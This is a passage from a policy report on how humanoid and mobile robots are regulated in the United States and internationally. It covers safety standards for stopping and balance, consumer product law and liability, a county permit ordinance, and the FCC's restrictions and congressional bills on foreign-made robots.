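Two other ISO projects are less likely to solve the problem. One is ISO 25874, a general safety standard for service and industrial robots, which was still a working draft in June 2026. ISO describes it as requirements common to both kinds of robot, and its scope excludes industrial robots that ISO 10218 already covers. The other is a test of how well legged robots walk. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (吴, 2026), published around the start of September 2026, reports that China led work on the first international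 standard for legged robots. The standard requires robots to be tested on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026). It is probably ISO 18646-5, a performance test that Prather and Keller listed as nearly finished in 2025. A robot that climbs stairs well may fall less often, but the test result does not show whether it can stop safely halfway up.

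### What the IEEE study group found

IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society set up a study group in 2024 to plan standards for humanoids. The group's chair, Aaron Prather of ASTM International, said that standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market, but that humanoids were developing too quickly for this, according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024). The group's report, by Prather, Keller and their colleagues, appeared in September 2025 and sets no requirements of its own. It covers classification, stability and human interaction, and treats stability as the main obstacle to using humanoids near people.

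The group proposed classifying robots on several scales instead of by a single definition of a humanoid. One scale describes movement, from a robot fixed to the floor to one that can climb with its hands. Another describes the people around the robot, from nobody to trained staff, then untrained members of the public, then children, older people and patients. With these scales, a committee could give much less weight to a robot's appearance and set stricter requirements for a walking robot in a hospital than for the same robot in a fenced part of a factory.

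The findings on stability are more worrying for anyone hoping to extend an existing standard. Engineers normally judge a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. ISO 10218, for example, requires the most critical functions of an industrial robot to reach performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades. This measure suits a circuit that either stops a motor or does not. But a humanoid can fall with every part working, for example because a worker bumped into it or the floor was wet. The group therefore considers it more useful to measure how often a robot keeps its balance in a given situation. It compares the problem to automated driving, where a separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses dangers that arise even when nothing has broken.

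Nobody had published a standard test for this kind of stability when the group reported. It suggested several, including pushing a standing robot, making it walk over uneven ground with different loads, and making it fall. In the fall test, engineers would record the force of the impact, the robot's final position, and whether and how quickly it recovered. A regulator could then set a pass mark. The group admits that there are far more combinations of task, floor, load and disturbance than anyone could test, and that good test results do not guarantee good results at work. It therefore also wants standards for checking the robot's controller, so that the robot changes its plan when it may be unable to do a task safely.

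Under most safety standards, a stop must not create new hazards. But to stop without falling, a walking humanoid may have to take another step or swing an arm, and either movement could hit someone. The group concluded that a standard for balancing robots cannot require makers to remove such hazards completely. It can only require them to reduce the risk and decide how much is acceptable in a given place.

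The group's report on human interaction also covers risks that have little to do with falling. People tend to expect humanlike abilities from a human-shaped robot and may trust it too much. The group questions whether cameras on the front of the head are enough for a robot that people can approach from any side. It recommends clear signals of what the robot is about to do and a controlled stance when people are near. It also warns that a robot can increase the strain on people working before or after it by changing the pace of a job, even if it never touches them. How often a humanoid may malfunction around people remained an open question.

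The group wanted standards bodies to divide this work. Prather's October 2025 presentation, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, proposed that organizations such as ASTM, IEEE and the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the measurements, while ISO and ANSI write rules for how robots should behave when they become unstable. Oitzman expected standards bodies to use the report to plan their projects.

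So far, the follow-up consists mostly of unfinished projects. The report's classification chapter includes an invitation to join a committee writing a standard on the subject. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* describes how a working group has asked experts about distance, touch, gaze and gesture. In June 2026, IEEE approved a project on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots, but it excludes industrial robots and came from a different IEEE society. ISO began its work on balancing robots before the study group reported, so that work did not result from the report.

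### The case for and against industry writing the rules

Companies that sell robots and components help write the standards for them, which creates a conflict of interest. Novanta says members benefit by learning early where the market and regulation are heading and by helping to shape the standards. It also describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as a central challenge. Flexible requirements are useful while designs are still changing, but they also suit a maker that would rather not meet a strict limit. A requirement to "minimize" the danger of a fall is much easier to satisfy than a maximum impact force. Lee's criticism of the household standard shows that a committee can spend years on a text and still leave out numerical requirements.

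Defenders of the current approach usually argue that regulators lack the expertise and speed to do better. The point about expertise is fairly convincing. OSHA has no standard for robots, and its 2021 guidance contains little about robots that balance. Writing a good test for humanoids requires knowledge of motors, sensors and control software that is concentrated in the companies and laboratories that build them. A regulator that wrote detailed requirements without their help might well choose a stop that works for an industrial arm but makes a humanoid fall over.

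The argument about speed is weaker. Balancing robots were already in use when ISO received the proposal for a standard covering them, and that standard may not be published until 2028. The manufacturers' part of the American mobile robot standard had no technical changes between 2020 and 2026. Consensus takes time because companies with different designs have to agree on the same text.

The government takes a stronger role in China. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's proposal includes standards for testing and safety, though these would not necessarily include a good one for stopping a robot. The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards, so even a government-led plan relies heavily on industry.

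Industry's expertise is a good reason to let it design the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk a warehouse worker should accept, since a loose limit saves money for the companies selling the robot and leaves the worker more likely to be injured. Prather and Keller call for manufacturers, regulators, researchers and users to agree on the limits. A regulator with only a few robot specialists could still publish a maximum impact force for a fall and leave engineers to work out how to measure it.

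## Rules for robots in homes and public places

OSHA's authority depends on employment, so it doesn't cover a family that buys a humanoid to do the laundry. OSHA also exempts people who hire a housekeeper for ordinary domestic work. Federal consumer product law and state liability law apply in the home instead, while states, counties and cities can set further rules for shops and streets. Most of these laws apply only after a robot has hurt someone or its maker has discovered a danger.

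### What the Consumer Product Safety Commission can do

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products that people use at home, at school or for recreation. Its main statute, the Consumer Product Safety Act, covers goods sold to consumers or made for their personal use, so it would cover a household humanoid such as 1X's NEO. It is less clear whether the Act covers robots that customers hire. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that cleans homes under the supervision of remote operators, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026). Because the customer never owns the robot, the company could argue that the robot is commercial equipment.

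The Act excludes some products that other agencies regulate. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including surgical robots, before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for road vehicles, including driverless cars, and can order recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones. A humanoid marketed for lifting patients out of bed might count as a medical device, but the CPSC would still regulate one that folds laundry.

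The CPSC does not approve products before sale. A maker has to certify that its product meets any mandatory safety standard that applies, and an independent laboratory generally has to test products for children aged 12 or under. But household robots have no mandatory standard of their own, and UL 3300, which covers consumer robots, is voluntary. A company can therefore start selling a household humanoid without showing the government how the robot stops.

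Once a robot is on sale, Section 15(b) of the Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the CPSC immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, although a company that is unsure whether it must report can generally take up to ten working days to investigate. A few complaints that a robot collapsed when its owner pressed stop could be enough to require a report, even if nobody was injured.

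This duty may be more demanding for robot makers than for most companies. A networked robot may send its maker a record of every fall, whereas a ladder manufacturer learns about a fall only if a customer complains. Under its regulations, the CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking reasonable care, so a maker could not easily excuse a failure to report by saying it hadn't read those records. The maximum civil penalty for failing to report is $120,000 per violation, or $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* explains that the CPSC is small and relies on these reports to find dangerous products.

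A report can lead to a recall. The company usually agrees to one and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. If it refuses, the CPSC can order a remedy after a formal hearing, or go to court if the danger is imminent. Federal law then prohibits anyone from selling the recalled product.

The repair for a recalled robot might be new software. The Segway, a two-wheeled scooter, needs its motors to balance, as a humanoid robot does. In 2003 its maker recalled about 6,000 scooters because riders could fall when the battery ran low, and offered a free software upgrade as the remedy.

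A recall does not by itself switch off robots already in people's homes, and some owners ignore recall notices. A maker with a remote disable could switch off the robots still in use. In December 2016, after recalling its Galaxy Note7 phones because of battery fires, Samsung sent American users an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging.

### What it would take to require a stop control

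The CPSC can also issue a mandatory standard, which would be the most direct way to require a stop control on household robots. Under the Act, such a standard should set performance requirements or require warnings and instructions. The agency would therefore have to specify a result, such as how quickly the robot must stop moving and how hard it may hit someone, and let the maker decide whether to use a red stop button.

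Before issuing the standard, the CPSC must find it reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. The benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and the agency must choose the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk. If companies have already adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, the CPSC must also find either that following it would not reduce the risk enough or that too few companies are likely to follow it. A robot maker opposing the rule could point to UL 3300, and the agency would need evidence that robots certified under it still injured people.

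The CPSC's attempt to require a kind of automatic stop on table saws shows how hard this can be. Its 2023 proposal would have limited how deeply a spinning blade could cut into a test probe standing in for a finger. To pass, a saw would have had to detect contact and stop or retract the blade within milliseconds. The agency projected that the rule would prevent or reduce the severity of 49,176 injuries and bring benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, according to a letter to the Senate from the National Consumers League (2026), an advocacy group.

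The CPSC withdrew the proposal in August 2025. On the same day it withdrew a 2014 proposal that would have required off-highway vehicles to resist rolling over. The agency said the withdrawn rules no longer matched its priorities and that it would act "where mandatory standards are truly necessary". The League objected that each proposal already had a risk assessment, product tests and a cost-benefit analysis supporting it.

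The evidence for a rule on household humanoids would be far weaker. So few are in homes that the CPSC has almost no injuries to count, and it cannot easily show that a stop control is worth its cost until more people own the robots and some owners are injured. Congress can shorten the process by ordering the agency to act, as it did in 2022 for dressers that tip over onto children.

### The Commission's position in 2026

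For about a year, the CPSC did not have enough members to use all its powers. It has five seats and normally needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and Douglas Dziak resigned that August, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only member, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

Enforcement continued because Feldman and Dziak had delegated authority before Dziak left, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *It Takes Three to Quorum* (2026). But the Act generally does not let the Commission delegate its power to issue subpoenas, so if a robot maker had refused to hand over its records of falls during that year, the agency would have had trouble forcing it to.

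The CPSC regained its quorum on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, according to the agency's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). It could lose it again. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More* (2026) notes that Feldman's term was due to end in October, although the law lets him stay for up to another year if nobody replaces him. If he left without a successor, the other two could act as a quorum for only six months.

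The commissioners have also probably lost their independence from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The CPSC's commissioners have similar protection, and Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) describes the ruling as new support for the view that this protection is also unconstitutional. If it is, a president could dismiss commissioners for supporting or opposing a robot standard.

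Any new robot program at the CPSC would compete for a shrinking budget. The agency has asked for $135 million for fiscal year 2027 and plans for 459 full-time staff, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). The agency had about $151 million and 545 employees in 2024. The administration has also proposed moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

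### Suing the maker of a home robot

Anyone injured by a defective robot, including a visitor who never bought it, can generally sue its maker without waiting for the CPSC to act. Product liability is mostly state law, and the two claims most relevant to a missing or poor stop control are design defect and failure to warn.

Many states use a test for design defects similar to one published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff usually has to show that the alternative was feasible when the maker sold the robot. The court then considers how much the alternative would have cost, how much injury it would have prevented, and whether it would have made the robot less useful or created new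 dangers.

Suppose a household humanoid carrying a laundry basket down a hallway miscalculates the gap and pins a visitor's arm against a door frame, and its motors keep pushing. The owner can stop the robot only through a phone app, which takes ten seconds to open, and the visitor's wrist breaks in that time.

The visitor's lawyer might propose a stop button on the robot's back as the alternative design. Such buttons are common on other machines and cheap to fit. The lawyer would still have to prove that a button would have prevented the injury. If the wrist broke after six seconds of pressure, the owner could probably have pressed the button in time. If it broke in the first half second, a button would not have helped, and the lawyer would do better to argue for a limit on the arm's force or a sensor that stopped the arm on contact.

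The maker could reply that a power-off button would have dropped a heavy robot onto the visitor. This is a serious defense, because an alternative that prevents one injury by causing a worse one is not reasonable. The lawyer would then need a better alternative, such as a button that releases the arms while the legs keep balancing. An expert could testify that this was feasible, but a competitor's robot that already did it would be much more persuasive.

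Suppose, as an invented example, that one in every 2,000 robots injures someone in this way during its lifetime, and that the average injury costs $500,000. The expected cost is $250 per robot. If the better stop would prevent 80% of these injuries, it would save $200 per robot, so a jury could reasonably expect the maker to fit it if it cost $150 but perhaps not if it cost $600. Real juries rarely have figures this precise, especially for a new product.

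California gives plaintiffs more help. They can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Consumer expectations could matter very much if the robot did have a stop button and fell on the visitor when the owner pressed it, since most people would expect a stop button to make the robot safer.

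A failure-to-warn claim would concern what the maker told people. The maker might advise people in the manual to stay two meters away from a moving robot, but the visitor never saw the manual, and a robot that works in hallways will often come closer. In states that follow the Institute's approach, a warning does not generally excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. Warnings matter more for dangers that people would not guess. If pressing stop makes the robot fall, the maker could use a label beside the button to warn the owner to move people away first.

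The shop that sold the robot could also be liable to the visitor, as could the company supervising it if a remote operator was steering it carelessly. An arbitration clause in the sales contract might prevent the owner from suing in court, but it would not usually bind a visitor who had not agreed to it.

Courts have heard this kind of argument about table saws. Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer in Massachusetts, badly injured a hand on a Ryobi saw and argued that it should have had a sensor that stopped the blade on contact with skin. The maker objected that the sensor would make a cheap, portable saw heavier and much more expensive. A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. Other juries have sided with saw makers, so the verdict did not force the industry to adopt the sensor. Someone injured by a humanoid could offer similar evidence if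 one company sold a reliable soft stop and others left it out.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. Even if Gruendel loses, an injured customer's lawyer would look for internal warnings of the kind he describes, because a maker that knew of a danger has a weaker defense and may face punitive damages.

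### San Mateo County's ordinance

Some local officials want rules in place before injuries happen. On August 11, 2026, the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, passed a resolution on the commercial use of humanoid robots. The resolution stated that California had no comprehensive framework for them. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote it, was concerned about robots in places such as restaurants and shops (Cartwright, 2026, *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*).

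San Mateo County's resolution only directed county staff to draft an ordinance, so it did not yet require anything of businesses with robots. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) nonetheless listed emergency kill switches among the "new requirements".

The ordinance that followed in September is broader in one way and apparently narrower in another. It no longer depends on whether a robot looks human. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026), it covers businesses in unincorporated parts of the county, meaning land outside any city, that use robots with all of these features:

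- cameras or sensors
- at least some operation without human control, in areas open to workers or the public
- a rechargeable lithium-ion battery

The ordinance would cover a two-legged robot carrying totes in a warehouse, and might cover a wheeled floor cleaner in a hotel lobby. It would not cover a coffee-making arm that runs on mains power. It would also not cover a humanoid that a family bought for itself, because the ordinance applies to businesses. Its definition avoids arguments about what counts as a humanoid but, like the ISO draft for balancing robots, excludes robots that a person steers all the time.

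A business would need a permit for its robots. It would have to disclose the manufacturer, the robot's safety record and any recalls, and show that it meets the applicable rules on battery safety, accessibility, privacy and food safety. The county would then know where many local robots were, which could help it contact affected businesses after a recall. Mueller told KQED that such data is very valuable to public agencies.

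Battery fires are the main physical danger the ordinance addresses. In thermal runaway, a damaged or faulty lithium-ion cell heats up, which speeds up the chemical reactions inside it and produces more heat. The fire can spread from cell to cell, release toxic gases and reignite after firefighters put it out. Businesses would pay a fee toward specialized equipment, inspections and training for emergency crews. A kill switch would do little about such a fire, because stopping the motors does not stop a reaction inside the battery.

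The ordinance would also require a business to submit an economic impact assessment and a plan for workers whose jobs the robots take over. The business, rather than the worker, would choose one of three remedies: move the worker to another job at equal or higher pay, give 60 days' notice and severance, or pay a "County Automation Impact Fee" into a retraining fund.

Accounts of the September ordinance in Occupational Health & Safety and in TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) do not mention a kill switch. Mueller told KQED in August that the aim was not to put guardrails on the technology. That aim fits a system of permits and fees better than a rule about robot design. If the county required a kill switch, a shop could install a stop button on the wall, but it could not redesign a robot that falls over when someone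 presses the button.

The supervisors approved the ordinance 4-0 in a first vote on September 15, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). The ordinance still needed final adoption and would take effect 30 days afterward.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that it was reasonable to start thinking about legislation, but that humanoids able to do practical tasks were at least ten years away. Digit's work in Georgia suggests that simple warehouse tasks are already possible, though Goldberg's doubts about dexterity apply more strongly to cooking or cleaning. If Goldberg is right, a permit system would take little work to run, because a county with few robots would have few permits to process.

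### Armed robots and delivery robots

Other state and local measures restrict what people may do with robots but do not require a way to stop them. Since 2022, California has required police departments to get approval from local elected officials for military equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles. When San Francisco's police submitted their policy that year, the city's supervisors first voted to let them use robots to kill in extreme situations. After protests, the supervisors explicitly banned the practice, according to *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. Massachusetts legislators proposed a bill in 2023 that would ban the sale and use of robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions such as military work.

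State laws on sidewalk delivery robots typically require a braking system that can bring the robot to a controlled stop. Virginia passed the first of these laws in 2017, and several other states, including Florida and Texas, followed. A controlled stop is easy for a small wheeled robot but much harder for a two-legged one. Whether a state's law would cover a two-legged delivery robot depends on its definition and weight limit.

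Cities can add their own conditions. A San Francisco ordinance began as a ban on delivery robots on public sidewalks and streets, but the city settled on permits (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2017). The San Francisco Public Works Code gives the public 20 days to comment on each application and requires a hearing. The 2017 rules also required a human operator to stay within 30 feet of a robot during testing. An operator that close can step in when a robot blocks a wheelchair or heads into traffic, whereas the state braking rules do not guarantee that anyone nearby can stop it.

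## Federal restrictions on foreign-made robots and the robot bills in Congress

County permits and state braking rules apply only within their own borders, but the federal government can keep a robot out of the whole American market. It did so for most new foreign-made humanoids on July 28, 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", a category that explicitly includes humanoids, to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable national-security risk. Several bills in Congress would also restrict robots by country of origin. These measures concern where a robot comes from and who might control it, but not whether it is physically safe to be near.

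### How the Covered List works

The FCC regulates devices that use radio waves, so a humanoid with Wi-Fi or 5G needs FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. Equipment on the Covered List cannot receive a new authorization. A company that sells a robot without authorization risks fines and seizure of the goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

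Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC can add equipment to the list only after a determination by national-security authorities. On July 27, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on robots. The FCC put it into effect the next day through notice DA 26-786, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

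The notice gives two security reasons. First, if the United States relies on foreign robots, a break in supply could disrupt its economy and national security. Second, hackers or foreign governments could use a networked robot's data to spy on Americans, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". As evidence, the determination cites an incident in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

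The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, beginning with drones and then home routers. It listed robots on the same day as power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid.

### Which robots the definition covers

An "advanced robotic device" is a mobile machine that meets all four criteria in the determination, which Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* sets out:

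1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere.

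The definition gives humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots as examples, but coverage does not depend on whether a machine looks human. It therefore does not need a workable definition of "humanoid", which the IEEE study group could not find. The second criterion also covers robots that a person steers remotely all the time, which both the ISO draft for balancing robots and San Mateo County's ordinance leave out.

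The definition is very broad. The law firm Cooley (2026) concludes that it appears to include many robot vacuums, robot lawn mowers and delivery robots. In August the FCC added that the definition may include automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along set paths in warehouses, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). It excludes fixed industrial robots, medical devices, drones, networked road vehicles, rail vehicles and underwater vehicles.

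A robot that meets the four criteria is on the list only if it is also "foreign-produced". The FCC took this test from the Buy American rules on government purchasing. To count as domestic, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

### Three machines under the rule

A new humanoid built in China, with two legs, cameras and Wi-Fi, meets all four criteria and fails the manufacturing test, so it cannot receive an FCC authorization without an exemption. The same would be true if a Japanese, German or American company owned the Chinese factory. A maker can keep importing and selling a model that the FCC authorized before July 28, 2026.

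A humanoid assembled in the United States can still count as foreign-produced if imported parts make up too much of its component cost. A hypothetical robot with $30,000 of components, $18,000 of them American, would fail the test because its American share is only 60%. If the maker replaced $3,000 of imported motors with American ones at the same price, the share would rise to 70% and the robot would pass. A new model with the same parts would fail in 2029. American design work would not help, because the test depends only on where the robot is manufactured and what its components cost.

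This matters to American companies because some depend on Chinese suppliers. *Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security* (Demaitre, 2026) reported that Tesla, which plans to build its Optimus humanoid in California, was using Chinese components in early 2026. The listing does not stop Tesla from importing a motor or battery by itself. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that robot components, unlike drone components, are not listed separately, but their cost still counts toward the finished robot's total cost.

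According to Morrison Foerster, the component test's cost threshold does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, so an American-assembled humanoid that qualified as one could contain any share of foreign parts. Sidley, Steptoe and Cooley describe the threshold without mentioning this exception. Even if the test includes this exception, a new humanoid might not qualify, because federal purchasing rules generally reserve the term "off-the-shelf" for products already sold in substantial quantities.

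The third machine, a welding arm bolted to a factory floor, is outside the definition wherever it was made. It cannot travel, and the exclusion for fixed robots lists the common types of industrial arm. Morrison Foerster warns that a nominally fixed machine is less certain to be excluded if someone can reposition it. If an integrator mounted the arm on a self-driving base with a camera and Wi-Fi, the combination would probably meet all four criteria.

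### What stays legal and how a maker can get an exemption

The listing applies to new models. It does not affect robots that people already own, and shops can keep selling models the FCC had already authorized, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. It also does not affect the federal government's purchase or use of robots, which most of the bills in Congress address.

A foreign producer can apply to the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, for a "Conditional Approval" that exempts a model or a class of robots. The application must list the nationality of board members, the owners of stakes of 5% or more, and all parts with their countries of origin, and it must explain why the robot is not made in the United States. The producer also has to submit a plan with deadlines for moving manufacturing there, which Sidley says must include figures for hiring, factory space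 and investment. Applications close on January 1, 2028.

The department assesses national-security risks, the supply chain and the company's commitment to American manufacturing. None of the information categories Steptoe lists covers how the robot stops or what happens when it falls.

The FCC granted its first conditional approvals on September 9, 2026, for four robot lawn mowers from Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). A Chinese humanoid maker is much less likely to get one. Morrison Foerster considers an application highly unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China, even if the applicant promises to build factories in the United States.

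### Software updates and the problem of adding a stop

Without an exception, the listing would have kept makers from updating older foreign humanoids that remain legal, even to issue a security patch. Rules that took effect in December 2025 bar makers from using the FCC's usual procedures for modifying authorized equipment once it is on the Covered List.

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least January 1, 2029, software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep the robot working with new operating systems. The waiver seems to cover an update that would make a robot sit down instead of collapsing when someone presses stop.

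Adding a physical stop button would be harder, because the general waiver does not cover hardware. Cooley says that makers may be able to petition for a separate hardware waiver, but that the change should not improve the robot's capability or alter its functionality. A new emergency stop arguably alters its functionality. A maker that wanted to add one to a foreign humanoid after a series of injuries might therefore need the FCC's permission, even if the Consumer Product Safety Commission supported the repair.

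In October 2026, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorized robot, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The recipient was apparently Intel. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reported that week that Intel had received a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots. The FCC has not settled its permanent rules for older equipment on the Covered List. It has also proposed ending imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so an existing authorization may not protect a product forever.

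### The bills in Congress

The FCC's action leaves government purchasing alone, but the Humanoid ROBOT Act (S. 3275) would restrict it. The bill, which Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *ROBOT Act of 2025*, also covers foreign investment and security research. It has three main provisions:

- Federal agencies could not buy humanoids designed, tested, developed or made by the governments of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, by companies under those countries' jurisdiction, or by certain related entities. Federal contractors could not use such robots in their government work.
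- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, could examine any investment from those countries in an American humanoid maker, however small the stake.
- The Commerce Department would have a year to report on the security threats from humanoids developed in those countries, including what happens to the data the robots collect.

The purchasing bans would start 180 days after the bill became law, and the Commerce Department could waive them for national security or research. The bill does not require a stop control or a physical-safety test. The Senate referred it to committee when it was introduced.

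The bill's definition of a humanoid also has a gap. To meet it, a robot must use AI, have a human-like body, be able to do human tasks and understand spoken or written commands. A warehouse humanoid that took instructions only from fleet-management software might not count, even if it came from a company the bill was meant to exclude.

The American Security Robotics Act (S. 4235) avoids this problem by covering unmanned ground vehicles in general. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced it on March 26, 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) shows it was referred to the homeland security committee. According to Senator Cotton's office, the bill would ban agencies from buying or operating these machines, including humanoids, if a "foreign entity of concern" made them.

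Starting one year after enactment, the bill would also bar the use of federal money, including grants, to pay for these robots, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*. Four agencies could receive narrow exemptions. Demaitre reported that many American laboratories use robots from the Chinese company Unitree, so the restriction on grants could reach well beyond government. The bill's stated purpose is to prohibit agencies from buying or operating certain robots, and neither its sponsors nor PRIA presents it as a rule on how a robot must stop.

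The *National Commission on Robotics Act* (H.R. 7334) would set up a commission of 18 experts to deliver an interim report after one year and final recommendations after two. It would not ban anything. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan and Bob Latta introduced the bill in early February 2026, and the House referred it to four committees. The Senate version, also titled the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), followed on June 4.

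According to Demaitre, the commission would study competitiveness, supply chains, the workforce and national security. Physical safety is not on that list. The commission could perhaps still recommend a stop requirement, but its recommendations would not bind robot makers. Any requirement would therefore need further action by Congress or an agency.

Two other proposals are both called the GUARD Act. One would require national-security agencies to review humanoids and four-legged robots made in China or other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in early June, eight weeks before the FCC's listing.

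The other, the "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act", is part of the annual defense bill that the House passed on July 22. It would only bar the Defense Department from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Cleary Trade Watch expects it to have a limited practical effect because the department already faces similar purchasing restrictions. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutdown rather than country of origin.

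### The June hearing and the case for a national strategy

Robot companies have asked Congress for more than protection from foreign competitors. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas, argued for a national robotics strategy at a House hearing on June 30, 2026. Its vice president of policy, Brendan Schulman, had welcomed the commission bill in February. He told Demaitre that the bill was timely because AI was quickly making robots more capable and foreign competition was intensifying. He also said that robots would help bring manufacturing back to the United States and make jobs safer.

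Other companies had made similar arguments that month. Robert Little of Novanta, the component supplier helping to write the ISO standard for balancing robots, said that large-scale reshoring was not feasible without automation. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, wanted a strategy that coordinated innovation, workforce training and federal policy. A3, the trade association that publishes the American robot standards, has also campaigned for a national strategy.

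There is a reasonable case for coordination, because robot makers currently deal with OSHA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the FCC and the Department of War, and none of these agencies is responsible for robots as a whole. But the companies would benefit from federal support for their industry, and their arguments in February were mostly about growth and competition. A strategy built around those goals could increase the number of robots in warehouses without making them easier to stop.

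### Criticism of the restrictions

IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some critics see the FCC's listing as "market protectionism" more than security. Some provisions support this view. The rule treats robots from Germany or Japan the same as those from China and counts parts from allied countries as foreign. A company that proved its robot was secure against hacking would still have to submit a plan for American factories to get an exemption.

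Dependence on foreign supply, one of the two risks the government identified, is a reason to restrict German robots too. A German factory could stop deliveries in a crisis, and production in the United States would reduce that danger. Cybersecurity, the other risk, is a weaker reason, because a carelessly programmed American robot can be as easy to hack as a foreign one, and the listing sets no security standard for American robots. Sidley notes that the Commerce Department took a narrower approach to networked cars, restricting links to China and Russia and phasing in the rules.

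Another weakness is the listing's breadth. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that vacuum cleaners may have been included by accident. Sidley disagrees, because the determination relies partly on a vulnerability in household robots that exposed camera footage and maps of people's homes. If consumer devices were an intended target, it is harder to explain why existing models can stay on sale. The likely reason is that an immediate ban would have hurt shops and owners, but keeping those models on sale means the listing reduces the risk only as new models replace old ones.

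Supporters consider the danger serious enough to justify these costs. UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* reports that the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, called the threat "real and documented" and the restrictions necessary. Some of the group's members compete with Chinese makers and so have an interest in the restrictions, but that does not disprove the risk. If an intruder can see through a household robot's camera, the same kind of weakness in a humanoid as heavy as an adult could lead to physical injury.

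### Country of origin and physical safety

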